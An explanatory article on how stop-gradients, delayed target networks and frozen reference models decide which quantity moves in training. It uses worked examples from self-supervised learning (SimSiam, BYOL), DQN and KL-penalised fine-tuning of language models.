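# Stop-gradients, target networks and frozen references: how training decides which quantity moves

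## How a stop-gradient, a delayed copy and a frozen copy decide what moves

Many methods for training a neural network work by pulling two quantities together, such as a prediction and its target, or a language model and an earlier version of itself. Often only one should move, and stop-gradients, target networks and frozen reference models are the usual ways to hold the other still. They are used in image recognition, game-playing programs and the fine-tuning of language models. In fine-tuning, developers penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, hoping to preserve behaviour they trust, such as refusing harmful requests, through further training.

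A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss is a single number that scores the output, with lower being better. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Software computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the loss, and the backward pass uses the chain rule to work out how the loss depends on each weight.

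Reinforcement learning (RL) suits problems with no answer key. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A language model is a policy whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). RL fine-tuning takes a model that can already write, samples responses from it, scores them and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) write the standard objective as the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

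### The stop-gradient and its smallest example

A stop-gradient, written sg(x), leaves the value of x unchanged but treats x as a constant when the software computes gradients. It is called `stop_gradient` in JAX and `detach` in PyTorch, two libraries for differentiating programs. No function in ordinary calculus behaves this way, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of one, not zero. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) therefore handles the stop-gradient as a symbol in a formal calculus of programs, with its own rules. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) give a simpler description in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*. They treat the loss as a function of two copies of the weights, one used outside the stop-gradient and one used inside. They set both copies to the current weights, then differentiate with respect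 to the outside copy only. They call the result a semi-gradient, a term from the reinforcement learning literature.

Suppose a starts at 0, b starts at 1, and the loss is (a − b)². The gradient is 2(a − b) for a and −2(a − b) for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves a and b to 0.2 and 0.8, then to 0.32 and 0.68. Their sum stays at 1, so they converge to 0.5.

With a stop-gradient on b, the loss becomes (a − sg(b))². It still starts at 1, and the first step still takes a to 0.2. But b now stays fixed, and a continues through 0.36 and 0.49 to 1. Both versions give the same loss for any pair (a, b), and both runs end with a loss of essentially zero. The loss curves would show that the second run was slower, because the gap closes by 20% a step instead of 40%, but not where a and b ended up.

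### Updates that descend no function

Without the factor of 2, the one-way update is (−(a − b), 0). This is not gradient descent on any function J(a, b). If it were, the slope of J along a would be a − b and its slope along b would be zero. A zero slope along b means that J does not depend on b, so its slope along a cannot depend on b either. This contradicts the required slope of a − b. The general test uses the Jacobian, the table of how each component of the update responds to each variable. For a gradient, this table must be symmetric, because the order of taking two derivatives makes no difference. Here its rows are (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so it is not symmetric, since the off-diagonal entries are 1 and 0.

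In this example the failure is harmless because b never moves, so the update is plain gradient descent on a function of a alone. But when the held quantity depends on the same weights as the moving one, each update also shifts the target, even though no gradient flows through it.

JAX's documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* works through an example from temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting future reward. The method moves its estimate for one state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. In the example, the first estimate is −0.1, the reward is 1 and the next estimate is 0.1, so the target is 1.1. With a stop-gradient on the target, the update direction for the three weights is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, the direction is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), so the first weight moves the opposite way. At a learning rate of 0.1,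 the stop-gradient update raises the estimate to 0.62. It also raises the target from 1.1 to 1.58, because the target is computed from the same weights, even though the gradient treats it as fixed. The full gradient raises the estimate only to 0.14 and lowers the target to 0.98. This leaves a smaller gap (0.84 against 0.96) and therefore a lower loss, but partly because the update lowers the estimate for the next state, which the observed reward gave no reason to do.

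A target that shares weights with the prediction can also move away from it during training. Suppose the prediction is a single weight θ and the target is 2θ. The squared gap is θ², and ordinary gradient descent brings θ to zero, where prediction and target agree. With a stop-gradient on the target, each update moves θ towards 2θ and away from zero, but the target then moves twice as far, so the loss keeps growing. If the target were θ/2, the same stop-gradient update would converge. Shen and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model f is regressed onto a held target T(f) and a full step replaces f with T(f). Training is then a fixed-point iteration that can stop only where f = T(f). Whether it gets there depends on how T responds to changes in f, which the loss function alone does not determine.

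Following the full gradient can lead training to a wrong answer that a stop-gradient avoids. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) shows this for MeanFlow, a method for training flow maps, which are networks that learn to carry random noise to realistic data in one or a few steps. The data came from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0, so everything could be calculated exactly. With the stop-gradient, the updates lead to the correct answer from all directions and stop only there. Without it, training settles on a standard deviation of about 0.41. This happens because MeanFlow substitutes noisy samples for an average it cannot compute, and the loss multiplies that noise by the network's own derivative before squaring it. The full gradient can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the derivative, which makes the output distribution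 too narrow. With the stop-gradient, the noise enters the update linearly and averages out.

The one-way update therefore needs its own convergence argument, which is sometimes available. Shen and colleagues show that for MeanFlow and three related objectives, the semi-gradient is not the gradient of any smooth function, but following it still leads to the true flow map, exponentially fast under mild conditions. They assume unlimited model capacity, infinitesimal steps and, for three of the four objectives, a perfect first stage of training, so their proof shows that such dynamics can converge but does not guarantee that a real network will.

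In real networks, the loss curve can be misleading. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, studied models that learn from unlabelled data by predicting one view of an image or video from another. Using the same symmetry test, they proved that neither the stop-gradient version of this training nor the version with a delayed copy descends a smooth function in general. They then trained video models for 300,000 steps. The objective reached its lowest value early on, but accuracy at classifying actions kept rising for a while, so stopping at the minimum loss would have been too soon. Accuracy later declined in the stop-gradient run and levelled off in the delayed-copy run. The weights never settled in either run.

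Policy gradients, the basic method of RL fine-tuning, have a related problem. The programmer writes a loss whose gradient, at the current weights and on data freshly sampled from the current policy, points towards higher reward, but this holds for only one step. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its introductory course on RL, warns that the loss on a given batch can fall to minus infinity while the policy gets worse, and "in fact, it usually will." The course recommends ignoring the loss and watching the average reward.

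### How far behind the held copy runs

A stop-gradient on the current value blocks the gradient but leaves the target free to change at the next update. To keep the target still for longer, one stores a second copy of the weights and computes the target from that. The network that gradient descent updates is then the online network, and a delayed copy that supplies its targets is a target network. The options differ mainly in how far the copy lags. Suppose the online weights drift steadily in one direction, and measure the lag in updates' worth of drift:

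| What supplies the held value | When it changes | Lag under steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient on the current value | every update | 0 |
| Hard copy, refreshed every K = 1,000 updates | all at once, at each refresh | climbs from 0 to 1,000 and drops back |
| Exponential moving average, η = 0.99 | every update, by 1% of the gap | settles at 100 |
| Frozen copy | never | grows for as long as training lasts |

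The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm for learning games, learns towards a delayed copy of itself that is refreshed all at once every K steps. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) analyse this hard copy in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*. Between refreshes the target is fixed, so the online network faces an ordinary regression problem and its loss measures how well it fits that target. Each refresh changes the problem. With K = 1 there is no delay. In their trials on a small grid world and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, training sometimes failed outright with short periods, was fast but then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

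An exponential moving average (EMA) updates the copy gradually instead of in jumps. After every update the copy becomes η × old copy + (1 − η) × current weights. With η = 0.99, the version from j updates ago has a weight of about 0.01 × 0.99ʲ in the copy, so the copy averages over roughly the last 100 updates. By the equations of Zhang and Ba, if each update moves the weights by a fixed amount, the gap between the weights and the copy settles at that amount divided by 1 − η, which gives the lag in the table. At η = 0.996, a value common in self-supervised learning, the lag would be 250 updates. Setting η to zero in effect gives the plain stop-gradient, as Ponce and colleagues point out, and setting it to one freezes the copy.

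The two ends of that scale also differ in where training can settle. If training with an EMA copy comes to rest, the copy catches up with the online network, and Ponce and colleagues observe that the conditions for resting are then the same as for a plain stop-gradient. The delay therefore affects the path training takes and its chance of settling, but not the points where it can settle. A frozen copy never catches up, so it does change those points, and it ties them permanently to wherever training began. In exchange, it avoids the awkward mathematics, because a penalty for distance from a frozen model is a proper function of the weights, with a proper gradient.

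### KL divergence and its two directions

With language models the quantities to pull together are probability distributions over the next token or over whole responses. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

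Suppose the anchor, the model from which the penalty measures distance, refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. After further training, the model refuses only half the time. Reverse KL, KL(trained model ‖ anchor), is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. Forward KL, KL(anchor ‖ trained model), is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. Reverse KL is larger because the trained model now often does something the anchor almost never did.

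In the opposite case, the anchor shows some behaviour 1% of the time and training makes it vanish. Reverse KL never rises above about 0.01 nats, however rare the behaviour becomes. Forward KL is already 0.08 nats when the probability falls to one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Roughly, reverse KL penalises gaining a behaviour more than losing one, and forward KL does the opposite. The standard penalty in RL fine-tuning is reverse KL. One convenience is that it is an average over the trained model's own outputs, which RL already samples.

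The order of the two distributions is a separate choice from which of them moves. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an RL system that illustrates this. Its encoder turns each observation into a compact representation, and its predictor guesses that representation before the observation arrives. Training uses KL(encoder ‖ predictor) twice, in the same order both times. The first term has a stop-gradient on the encoder and a weight of 1, so it moves the predictor. The second has the stop-gradient on the predictor and a weight of 0.1, so it moves the encoder towards representations that are easier to predict. Both sides can therefore move by different amounts, just as a and b in the earlier example would meet at about 0.91 if a were pulled ten times as hard as b. Both terms switch off below 1 nat, which helps keep training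 from making prediction trivial by removing nearly all information about the input from the representations.

### Holding a side still and trusting it

Hafner and colleagues had a good reason to make the predictor do most of the moving: the encoder has seen the observation and the predictor has not. But a stop-gradient only determines which side moves, whether or not the other side is right. In the two-number example, if the true value is 1, the one-way update moves the 0 to exactly the right value. If the true value is 0, the same update moves the only correct number to 1, whereas ordinary descent would have stopped halfway.

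The reasons for trusting the side held fixed vary greatly between methods. A temporal-difference target contains one real reward, which is weak evidence that the target is right. In self-supervised learning, the target initially comes from a network with random weights, so there is no reason to think it is correct. The stop-gradient is there to prevent collapse, in which every input gets the same representation. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved for a simple linear network that removing the stop-gradient can drive the weights to zero. A frozen reference model is only as trustworthy as the testing it went through before it was frozen, and the penalty for moving away from it preserves good and bad behavior alike.

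## SimSiam and BYOL: blocking the gradient on one branch

One common form of self-supervised learning starts by making two randomly altered copies of an unlabelled photo, called views, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or blurring it. The network turns each view into a representation, a list of numbers, and training makes the two representations more similar. For them to match, they can't depend on the crop or the colour shift, so ideally the network learns to represent what the photo shows.

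Collapse is a much easier way to match the representations in each pair, since a constant output matches every pair perfectly. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR rule out collapse by also pushing apart the representations of different photos, but they often need thousands of photos in each batch. BYOL and SimSiam, both from 2020, don't push representations apart, so the constant solution still has the lowest possible loss. They avoid it with a stop-gradient and a small extra network called the predictor.

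### How the two methods work

SimSiam is the simpler method, although it came slightly later. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, describe a training step as follows:

1. Make two views of a photo, x₁ and x₂.
2. Pass both through the same encoder f, giving z₁ and z₂, each a list of 2,048 numbers. The encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with three extra layers on top.
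3. Pass z₁ through the predictor h, a two-layer network.
4. Compare h(z₁) with sg(z₂). The loss is −1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and higher otherwise.
5. Swap the two views, repeat steps 3 and 4, average the two losses and update both f and h.

The gradient reaches the encoder only through x₁ in the first comparison and only through x₂ after the swap. The encoder therefore changes at every step, and so do the targets.

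*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which has the same layout but computes z₂ with a separate target network. The target network's weights are an EMA of the online network's weights, and only the online network has a predictor. The EMA's η starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training, so the target network changes more and more slowly. After training, the user keeps only the online encoder.

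BYOL grew out of an experiment with a frozen target. Grill and colleagues froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs. They tested both with linear evaluation, which freezes a network and trains a simple classifier on its representations using labelled photos. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, the random network reached 1.4% accuracy and the network trained to predict it reached 18.8%. The improved network can then supply the target for the next one, and BYOL repeats this process continuously.

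### What happens without each part

Chen and He trained SimSiam for 100 passes through ImageNet with and without the stop-gradient, leaving everything else the same. Accuracy was 67.7% with it and 0.1% without it, no better than guessing. Training that diverges can also end at 0.1%, so they checked two other measures. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum of −1 and the spread of the outputs across photos fell to zero, both signs that the network was producing the same output for every photo. With the stop-gradient, the spread stayed close to the value expected if the outputs pointed evenly in all directions.

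Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%, even with the stop-gradient in place. Without a predictor, the two swapped comparisons are z₁ against sg(z₂) and z₂ against sg(z₁), and their averaged gradient is exactly half the gradient of comparing z₁ with z₂ directly, so the stop-gradient only halves the step size. Freezing the predictor at random weights caused a different failure, in which the loss stayed high and accuracy reached only 1.5%. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch. Removing it from the extra layers and the predictor reduced accuracy to 34.6%, but the outputs did not collapse, so batch normalisation is not what prevents collapse.

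Grill and colleagues varied the target in BYOL, training for 300 passes each time:

| Target network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen at its random starting weights (η = 1) | 18.8% |
| EMA, η = 0.999 | 69.8% |
| EMA, η = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| EMA, η = 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Current online weights with a stop-gradient (η = 0) | 0.3% |

The last row seems to contradict SimSiam, which also uses a stop-gradient on the current weights. Grill and colleagues found most of the explanation themselves when they raised the predictor's learning rate and BYOL without the EMA reached 66.5%. The EMA is therefore not essential for avoiding collapse, though it still added six points here. It is also not enough by itself, since BYOL with the EMA but no predictor scored 0.2%. Chen and He point out that the EMA had hidden the importance of the stop-gradient, because a delayed copy always comes with one.

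### A model with two numbers

A model with only two weights shows why the method needs both the stop-gradient and the predictor. Let each photo be a single number s, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its views are x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise with variance σ². The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Using the squared gap as the loss,

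L = ½ E[(pwx₁ − wx₂)²] = ½ w² [p²(1 + σ²) − 2p + (1 + σ²)]

The constant solution is w = 0, where the loss is zero. Suppose training takes very small steps, so that each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient.

Without a stop-gradient, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −w [(1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²)]

The bracket is positive for every p, so w always shrinks, whatever the predictor. With σ² = 0.25, the bracket's smallest value is 0.45, at p = 0.8. Even if p stayed at 0.8 throughout, w would fall to about 1% of its starting size by t = 10.

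With a stop-gradient on wx₂, the rates become

dw/dt = −pw (p(1 + σ²) − 1)

dp/dt = −w² (p(1 + σ²) − 1)

Both are zero at p = 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 here, for any w. This p gives the best prediction of one view from the other, and it is below 1 because part of x₁ is noise that x₂ does not share. When p is between 0 and 0.8, the prediction is too small, and the update enlarges it by raising both p and w. Raising w also enlarges the target, but the gradient leaves out this effect. When p is above 0.8, w shrinks.

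The two versions of dw/dt differ by the term −w(1 + σ² − p), which the stop-gradient removes. This term pulls the target towards the prediction, and it shrinks w whenever p is below 1.25. At p = 0.8 it is the only force on w, so removing it leaves w unchanged.

With no predictor (p fixed at 1), the stop-gradient version becomes dw/dt = −σ²w, and w shrinks again. Without the stop-gradient, dw/dt = −2σ²w, so the stop-gradient only halves the speed of collapse, as in Chen and He's argument. w shrinks because the noise makes the predictions too large on average, and with p fixed, only a smaller w can reduce them.

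Starting from w = 1 and p = 1, with σ² = 0.25, the outcomes are:

| Version | dw/dt | Final w | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop-gradient, p learned | −w[(1 − p)² + 0.25(1 + p²)] | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient, p fixed at 1 | −0.25w | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient, p learned | −pw(1.25p − 1) | 0.8 | 0.144 |

The only version that learns anything has the highest final loss.

A model with both parts can still collapse. Under the two rates, w² − p² stays constant during training. Starting from w = 0.5 and p = 1, it equals −0.75, so w reaches zero when p has fallen only to about 0.87, and the model collapses. If the predictor learns ten times faster, the constant quantity is w² − p²/10, and w is still about 0.46 when p reaches 0.8. This may be part of the reason why BYOL could train without the EMA when its predictor learned faster, though a model with two weights is not enough to establish that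 for a network with millions.

### What the published theories explain

The two-number model is part of a linear theory by Tian and colleagues, who replace w and p with matrices. They assume that the data and the noise vary equally in all directions, that the target network is always a scaled copy of the online one, and that the predictor's matrix is symmetric. Under these assumptions, the predictor's matrix gradually lines up with the correlation matrix of the encoder's outputs, which records how much the outputs vary together. Once the two line up, the problem splits into separate directions, each with its own w and p.

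Their equations also include weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight towards zero. It erases the effect of the starting values, but it also creates a threshold. In the two-number model with w and p equal and a decay rate of 0.1, a direction that starts with p below about 0.12 shrinks to zero, while one that starts above this grows until p is about 0.68. Similarly, when Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, some directions grew and others shrank towards zero.

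The theory led to DirectPred, which calculates a linear predictor from the correlation matrix instead of training it. On ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for BYOL with a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL with its usual two-layer predictor. These results are good evidence that the theory captures much of what the predictor does.

Their experiments also complicate the finding that the EMA is not essential. On STL-10, a smaller set of photos, a symmetric linear predictor reached 75.1% accuracy with the EMA and 36.6% without it, while an unrestricted linear predictor lost less than two points without the EMA. A nearly optimal predictor is evidently not enough, although Grill and colleagues had suggested that the EMA helps mainly by keeping the predictor close to the best possible one. When Tian and colleagues repeatedly replaced the predictor with an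 estimate of the best linear one, accuracy on STL-10 was at most 41%, against 74–75% for a linear predictor trained normally.

Tian and colleagues analysed the squared gap between representations, but BYOL and SimSiam normally compare only their directions. The two-number model cannot capture this comparison either, because a single number's direction is only its sign. In *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022) analysed both losses for a linear network with a DirectPred predictor and normally distributed random inputs. Let λ be the predictor's strength in one direction, which rises with how much the representations vary in that direction. Under the squared loss, the representation z in that direction changes at a rate proportional to λ(1 − λ)z. It grows when λ is below 1 and shrinks when λ is above 1, so every direction keeps some variation.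 Under the directional loss, the directions that survive tend towards equal strength, but not towards a fixed level. The stop-gradient and predictor therefore have much the same effect as an explicit rule that each direction must vary.

For the squared loss, the formulas of Halvagal and colleagues match the two-number model with the noise set to zero. This explains why they find that learning stops when the predictor is removed, while Tian and colleagues find that the weights shrink to zero. In the two-number model the weights shrink at rate σ², which is zero without noise. For the directional loss, the theory of Halvagal and colleagues predicts that a network without a predictor avoids collapse but learns impractically slowly, whereas Chen and He observed a collapse. Something in a real network, perhaps its nonlinear layers or the noise between views, must account for the difference.

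The network learns slowly along directions with small λ, because λ multiplies the learning rate. Halvagal and colleagues used this analysis to design IsoLoss, a loss that evens out the learning speeds across directions, and with it they could train without the EMA.

### Collapse that the stop-gradient does not prevent

These theories barely cover network size, which matters a great deal in practice. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) reported that SimSiam reached 68.1% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but only 30.0% with a ResNet-18. BYOL reached 47.5% with the same ResNet-18, so the small network was capable of better. SimSiam did even worse, at 16.8%, with a ResNet-34, which has more layers than a ResNet-18 but representations of the same width.

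The cause was partial collapse, in which some of the numbers in each representation were constant or could be worked out from the others, so they carried no extra information. SimSiam's usual check, the spread of each output, misses the second kind, because two numbers can vary widely while always moving together. Li and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on different fractions of ImageNet for the same number of steps. The representations did best on a quick test when the network was trained on only 5% of the photos, and more data made the results worse. The loss showed no such turning point. Across 22 trained models, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, a measure of collapse alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 95%. The loss can be low because the network predicts well or because it has less left to predict, and only the measure of collapse distinguishes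 these cases.

Li and colleagues also found a fix that didn't change the loss function. For part of training, they fed the network a changing stream of photos instead of cycling through the full set, which raised the ResNet-18 to 48.3%. So the finding that SimSiam needs no EMA depends on a large enough network or a suitable way of presenting the data.

Data that a network cannot fit consistently may be a more general cause of collapse. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) removed the network and trained representations of samples and class labels directly, pulling each sample towards its label. When every sample belonged clearly to one class, the labels stayed apart. They then tied a fraction r of the samples to all the classes at once. Without a stop-gradient, the labels merged into a single point, however small r was. They merged at a rate proportional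 to r, so with 5% of such samples the merging was about 20 times slower than the initial fitting, and a run could look healthy for a long time before it failed.

Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the training data rose and then fell while the loss kept improving. Adding a linear predictor and a stop-gradient kept the accuracy high and the labels apart, though the final loss was higher. Mathematically, training with the stop-gradient can settle with the predictor's squared strength equal to 1 − r in some directions, where the labels stay separate, and 1 in others, where they merge. This resembles the two-number model, where the predictor settles at 0.8 and so absorbs a mismatch that would otherwise shrink the encoder. Some directions still collapse, and Yao and colleagues note that complete collapse can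 occasionally happen in long runs.

Another explanation emphasises the shape of the head, the small network between the main encoder and the loss. In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) proves that under certain conditions a smooth, nonlinear head makes the collapsed state unstable, because the loss curves downwards in some direction and gradient descent can escape that way. Linear heads lack this curvature, as do heads built from ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Chaudhry started SimSiam close to collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, without batch normalisation. Smooth heads escaped, while ReLU heads stayed trapped at small learning rates.

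This does not make the stop-gradient unnecessary, because Chaudhry's proof assumes that something, such as a stop-gradient, keeps the gradient from vanishing near collapse. Curvature is also an incomplete test when the update does not descend the loss. In the two-number model, the loss never curves downwards in w, yet with the stop-gradient w still grows away from zero whenever p is between 0 and 0.8. Chaudhry's argument assumes that the head has already adapted to the encoder, which corresponds to p = 0.8, where w neither grows nor shrinks. But near w = 0, p hardly moves because it learns at a rate proportional to w², so w has plenty of time to grow if a linear predictor starts below 0.8. Chaudhry observed that linear heads could eventually drift out of collapse.

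### Using an explicit penalty instead

If the stop-gradient works by keeping representations varied, a training method could encourage variety directly. Barlow Twins and VICReg do this with penalties that discourage the numbers in a representation from duplicating one another. In *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022), Liu, Suganuma and Okatani connected these methods to BYOL and SimSiam. They extended the theory of Tian and colleagues under similar assumptions and derived a hidden constraint that pushes the numbers in a representation to become uncorrelated. When they measured the representations of ImageNet photos during training, the correlations fell in both BYOL and SimSiam.

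They then put all the features on a common scale, removed the stop-gradient and added the constraint to the loss as an explicit penalty. The resulting method did about as well on ImageNet as BYOL, SimSiam and other methods with explicit penalties. This result is stronger evidence than the falling correlations alone, which could have been a side effect. It also shows that the stop-gradient can prevent collapse but isn't required. With an explicit penalty, training follows the gradient of a proper loss, and a constant output no longer minimizes that loss.

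A stop-gradient can cause the opposite problem in a different kind of model. Flow matching trains a network to turn random starting points into realistic images by predicting the velocity at each point along the path. Most systems draw the starting points from a fixed bell curve. *Better Source, Better Flow* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) instead trains a second network to choose the distribution of starting points for each text prompt. The target velocity is the final image minus the starting point, so the second network affects both the input and the target.

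With ordinary gradients, the starting points for each prompt tended to collapse to a single point, because this made the target velocities easier to predict. Kim and colleagues tried a stop-gradient on the target velocity, as in self-supervised learning. In some of their two-dimensional tests, the variance of the starting points then exploded, even with a mild penalty on the variance. Starting points that are far apart are easier to distinguish, so it is easier to predict where each path leads. They also require larger velocities, but because the target is held constant, the second network receives no gradient to reduce those velocities.

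Blocking the gradient helps in SimSiam because the blocked part shrinks the representations, but in these flow-matching tests the blocked part was evidently helping to keep the starting points from spreading out. Kim and colleagues dropped the stop-gradient and used a stronger penalty that keeps the variance close to 1 while leaving the average free to move. On ImageNet, training failed completely without any penalty. With the penalty, the model's FID was 2.77, compared with 3.04 when the starting points came from the usual fixed bell curve. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

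## DQN: learning towards a delayed copy

In Q-learning, the target depends partly on the learner's own estimate of future reward, whereas in SimSiam and BYOL it comes from another view of the same photo. Each update can shift that estimate, and sometimes the target moves away faster than the network can approach it. To slow this movement, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, computes its targets from an old copy of itself.

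### Q-values and the DQN update

A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of waiting multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, often 0.99. An agent that knew the true Q-values could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest one. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

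Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and E averages over chance. Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates and moves each one towards the right-hand side, using the reward and next state the agent observed. Building a target from another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step instead of waiting for the game to end, but it also passes errors from one estimate to another.

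Classical Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so DQN uses a network that takes in the screen and outputs one Q-value for each action. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent plays and stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience.
2. It draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
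3. For each one, it computes the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), where θ⁻ are the target network's weights. If the game ended there, y is just r.
4. It adjusts the online weights θ to bring Q(s, a; θ) closer to y, treating y as a constant.
5. Every K updates, it copies θ into θ⁻.

Unlike a table, a network generalises between similar screens. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that combining this generalisation with bootstrapped targets adds a source of instability. An update to one Q-value changes many others, including those used to compute the targets.

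DQN's developers tested the replay buffer and the target network separately, training each version for 10 million frames. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |

Replay made the larger difference in all three games. Adding the target network to replay raised the scores by a further 32%, 21% and 82%. Each score is the best average reached at any point in training, so a run could score well even if its performance later collapsed.

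All four versions treated the target as a constant when computing gradients. The versions without a target network computed the target from the current weights, as if K were 1. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the delay, not of blocking the gradient.

### What the full gradient would do

An alternative to DQN's semi-gradient is to let the gradient flow through the target as well, so that training minimises the squared gap between prediction and target by adjusting both. Training would then descend a real loss, and the value estimates could not chase a target that rises with them.

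The JAX example showed one drawback, an unjustified change to the next state's estimate. Random transitions cause a more serious problem. For a given state and action, the average squared gap splits into two parts:

E[(Q − y)²] = (Q − E[y])² + Var(y)

The expected squared error between the prediction and the target y is the sum of the squared Bellman error, which training should reduce, and the variance of y across the possible next states. If training treats y as a constant, the variance has no gradient and the update moves the prediction towards the average target. If the gradient flows through y, training also reduces the variance by making the estimated values of the possible next states more alike, even when their true values differ.

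Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B ends the game with a reward of 1, and C ends it with 0. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and semi-gradient learning with a table finds them. Minimising the average squared gap between each value and its target instead gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. More data or a better optimiser would not help, because these wrong values have a lower total loss per game (0.125) than the correct ones (0.25).

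The bias arises because the gradient of the squared Bellman error is a product of two averages, the average gap and the average gradient of the gap. Using the same sampled next state in both gives the average of a product instead. Two independent next states from the same starting point would remove the bias, hence the name "double-sampling problem". A simulator that can rewind could supply them, but an agent playing straight through sees only one outcome. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the bias disappears. The full gradient of MeanFlow has much the same problem.

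The semi-gradient avoids a bias but gives up the guarantee that comes with descending a loss. Delaying the target is a separate choice, meant to limit the resulting instability.

### Two states with values w and 2w

The earlier example of a target that is always twice the prediction arises naturally in Q-learning. Suppose a model with one weight, w, gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Each state has one action, which leads to state 2. All rewards are zero, so the true values are both zero, and the model can represent them exactly with w = 0.

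Suppose the agent trains only on the transition from state 1 to state 2. The target is 2γw⁻, where w⁻ is the weight in the target network. If the online network fits this target fully before each refresh, every refresh multiplies w by 2γ, or 1.98 at γ = 0.99. Starting from 1, w goes to 1.98, 3.92 and 7.76. The values keep getting worse even though the loss reaches zero before every refresh.

Sampling both states equally helps, but not enough. The fit now minimises

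(w − 2γw⁻)² + (2w − 2γw⁻)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γw⁻, so each refresh multiplies w by 6γ/5. This factor is below 1 only if γ is below 5/6. At γ = 0.99 it is 1.188, so w still grows without limit.

A longer delay slows the growth. Return to the case with only the first transition, and let each update close 1% of the gap to the target. Each refresh then multiplies w by 1.98 − 0.98 × 0.99ᴷ, with these results:

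| Refresh period K | Growth of w over 1,000 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 17,000-fold |
| 100 | about 125-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.98-fold |

After 10,000 updates, w has also grown more than 900-fold in the run with K = 1,000. The target network only delayed the instability, though a developer who stopped training early might conclude that the instability was gone. The full gradient would still bring w to zero, and it is unbiased here because the transitions are deterministic.

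This instability needs three ingredients, together known as the deadly triad. *Deep RL 1*, a set of lecture slides, lists them as function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning from data that the current policy did not produce. Removing any one of them fixes the example:

- With a table, the two values no longer share a weight, and both shrink to zero.
- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed total reward, which is zero.
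- On-policy, an agent that reaches state 2 stays there, so nearly all its data would come from state 2. At γ = 0.99, the fitted updates are stable if state 1 supplies less than about 4% of the data.

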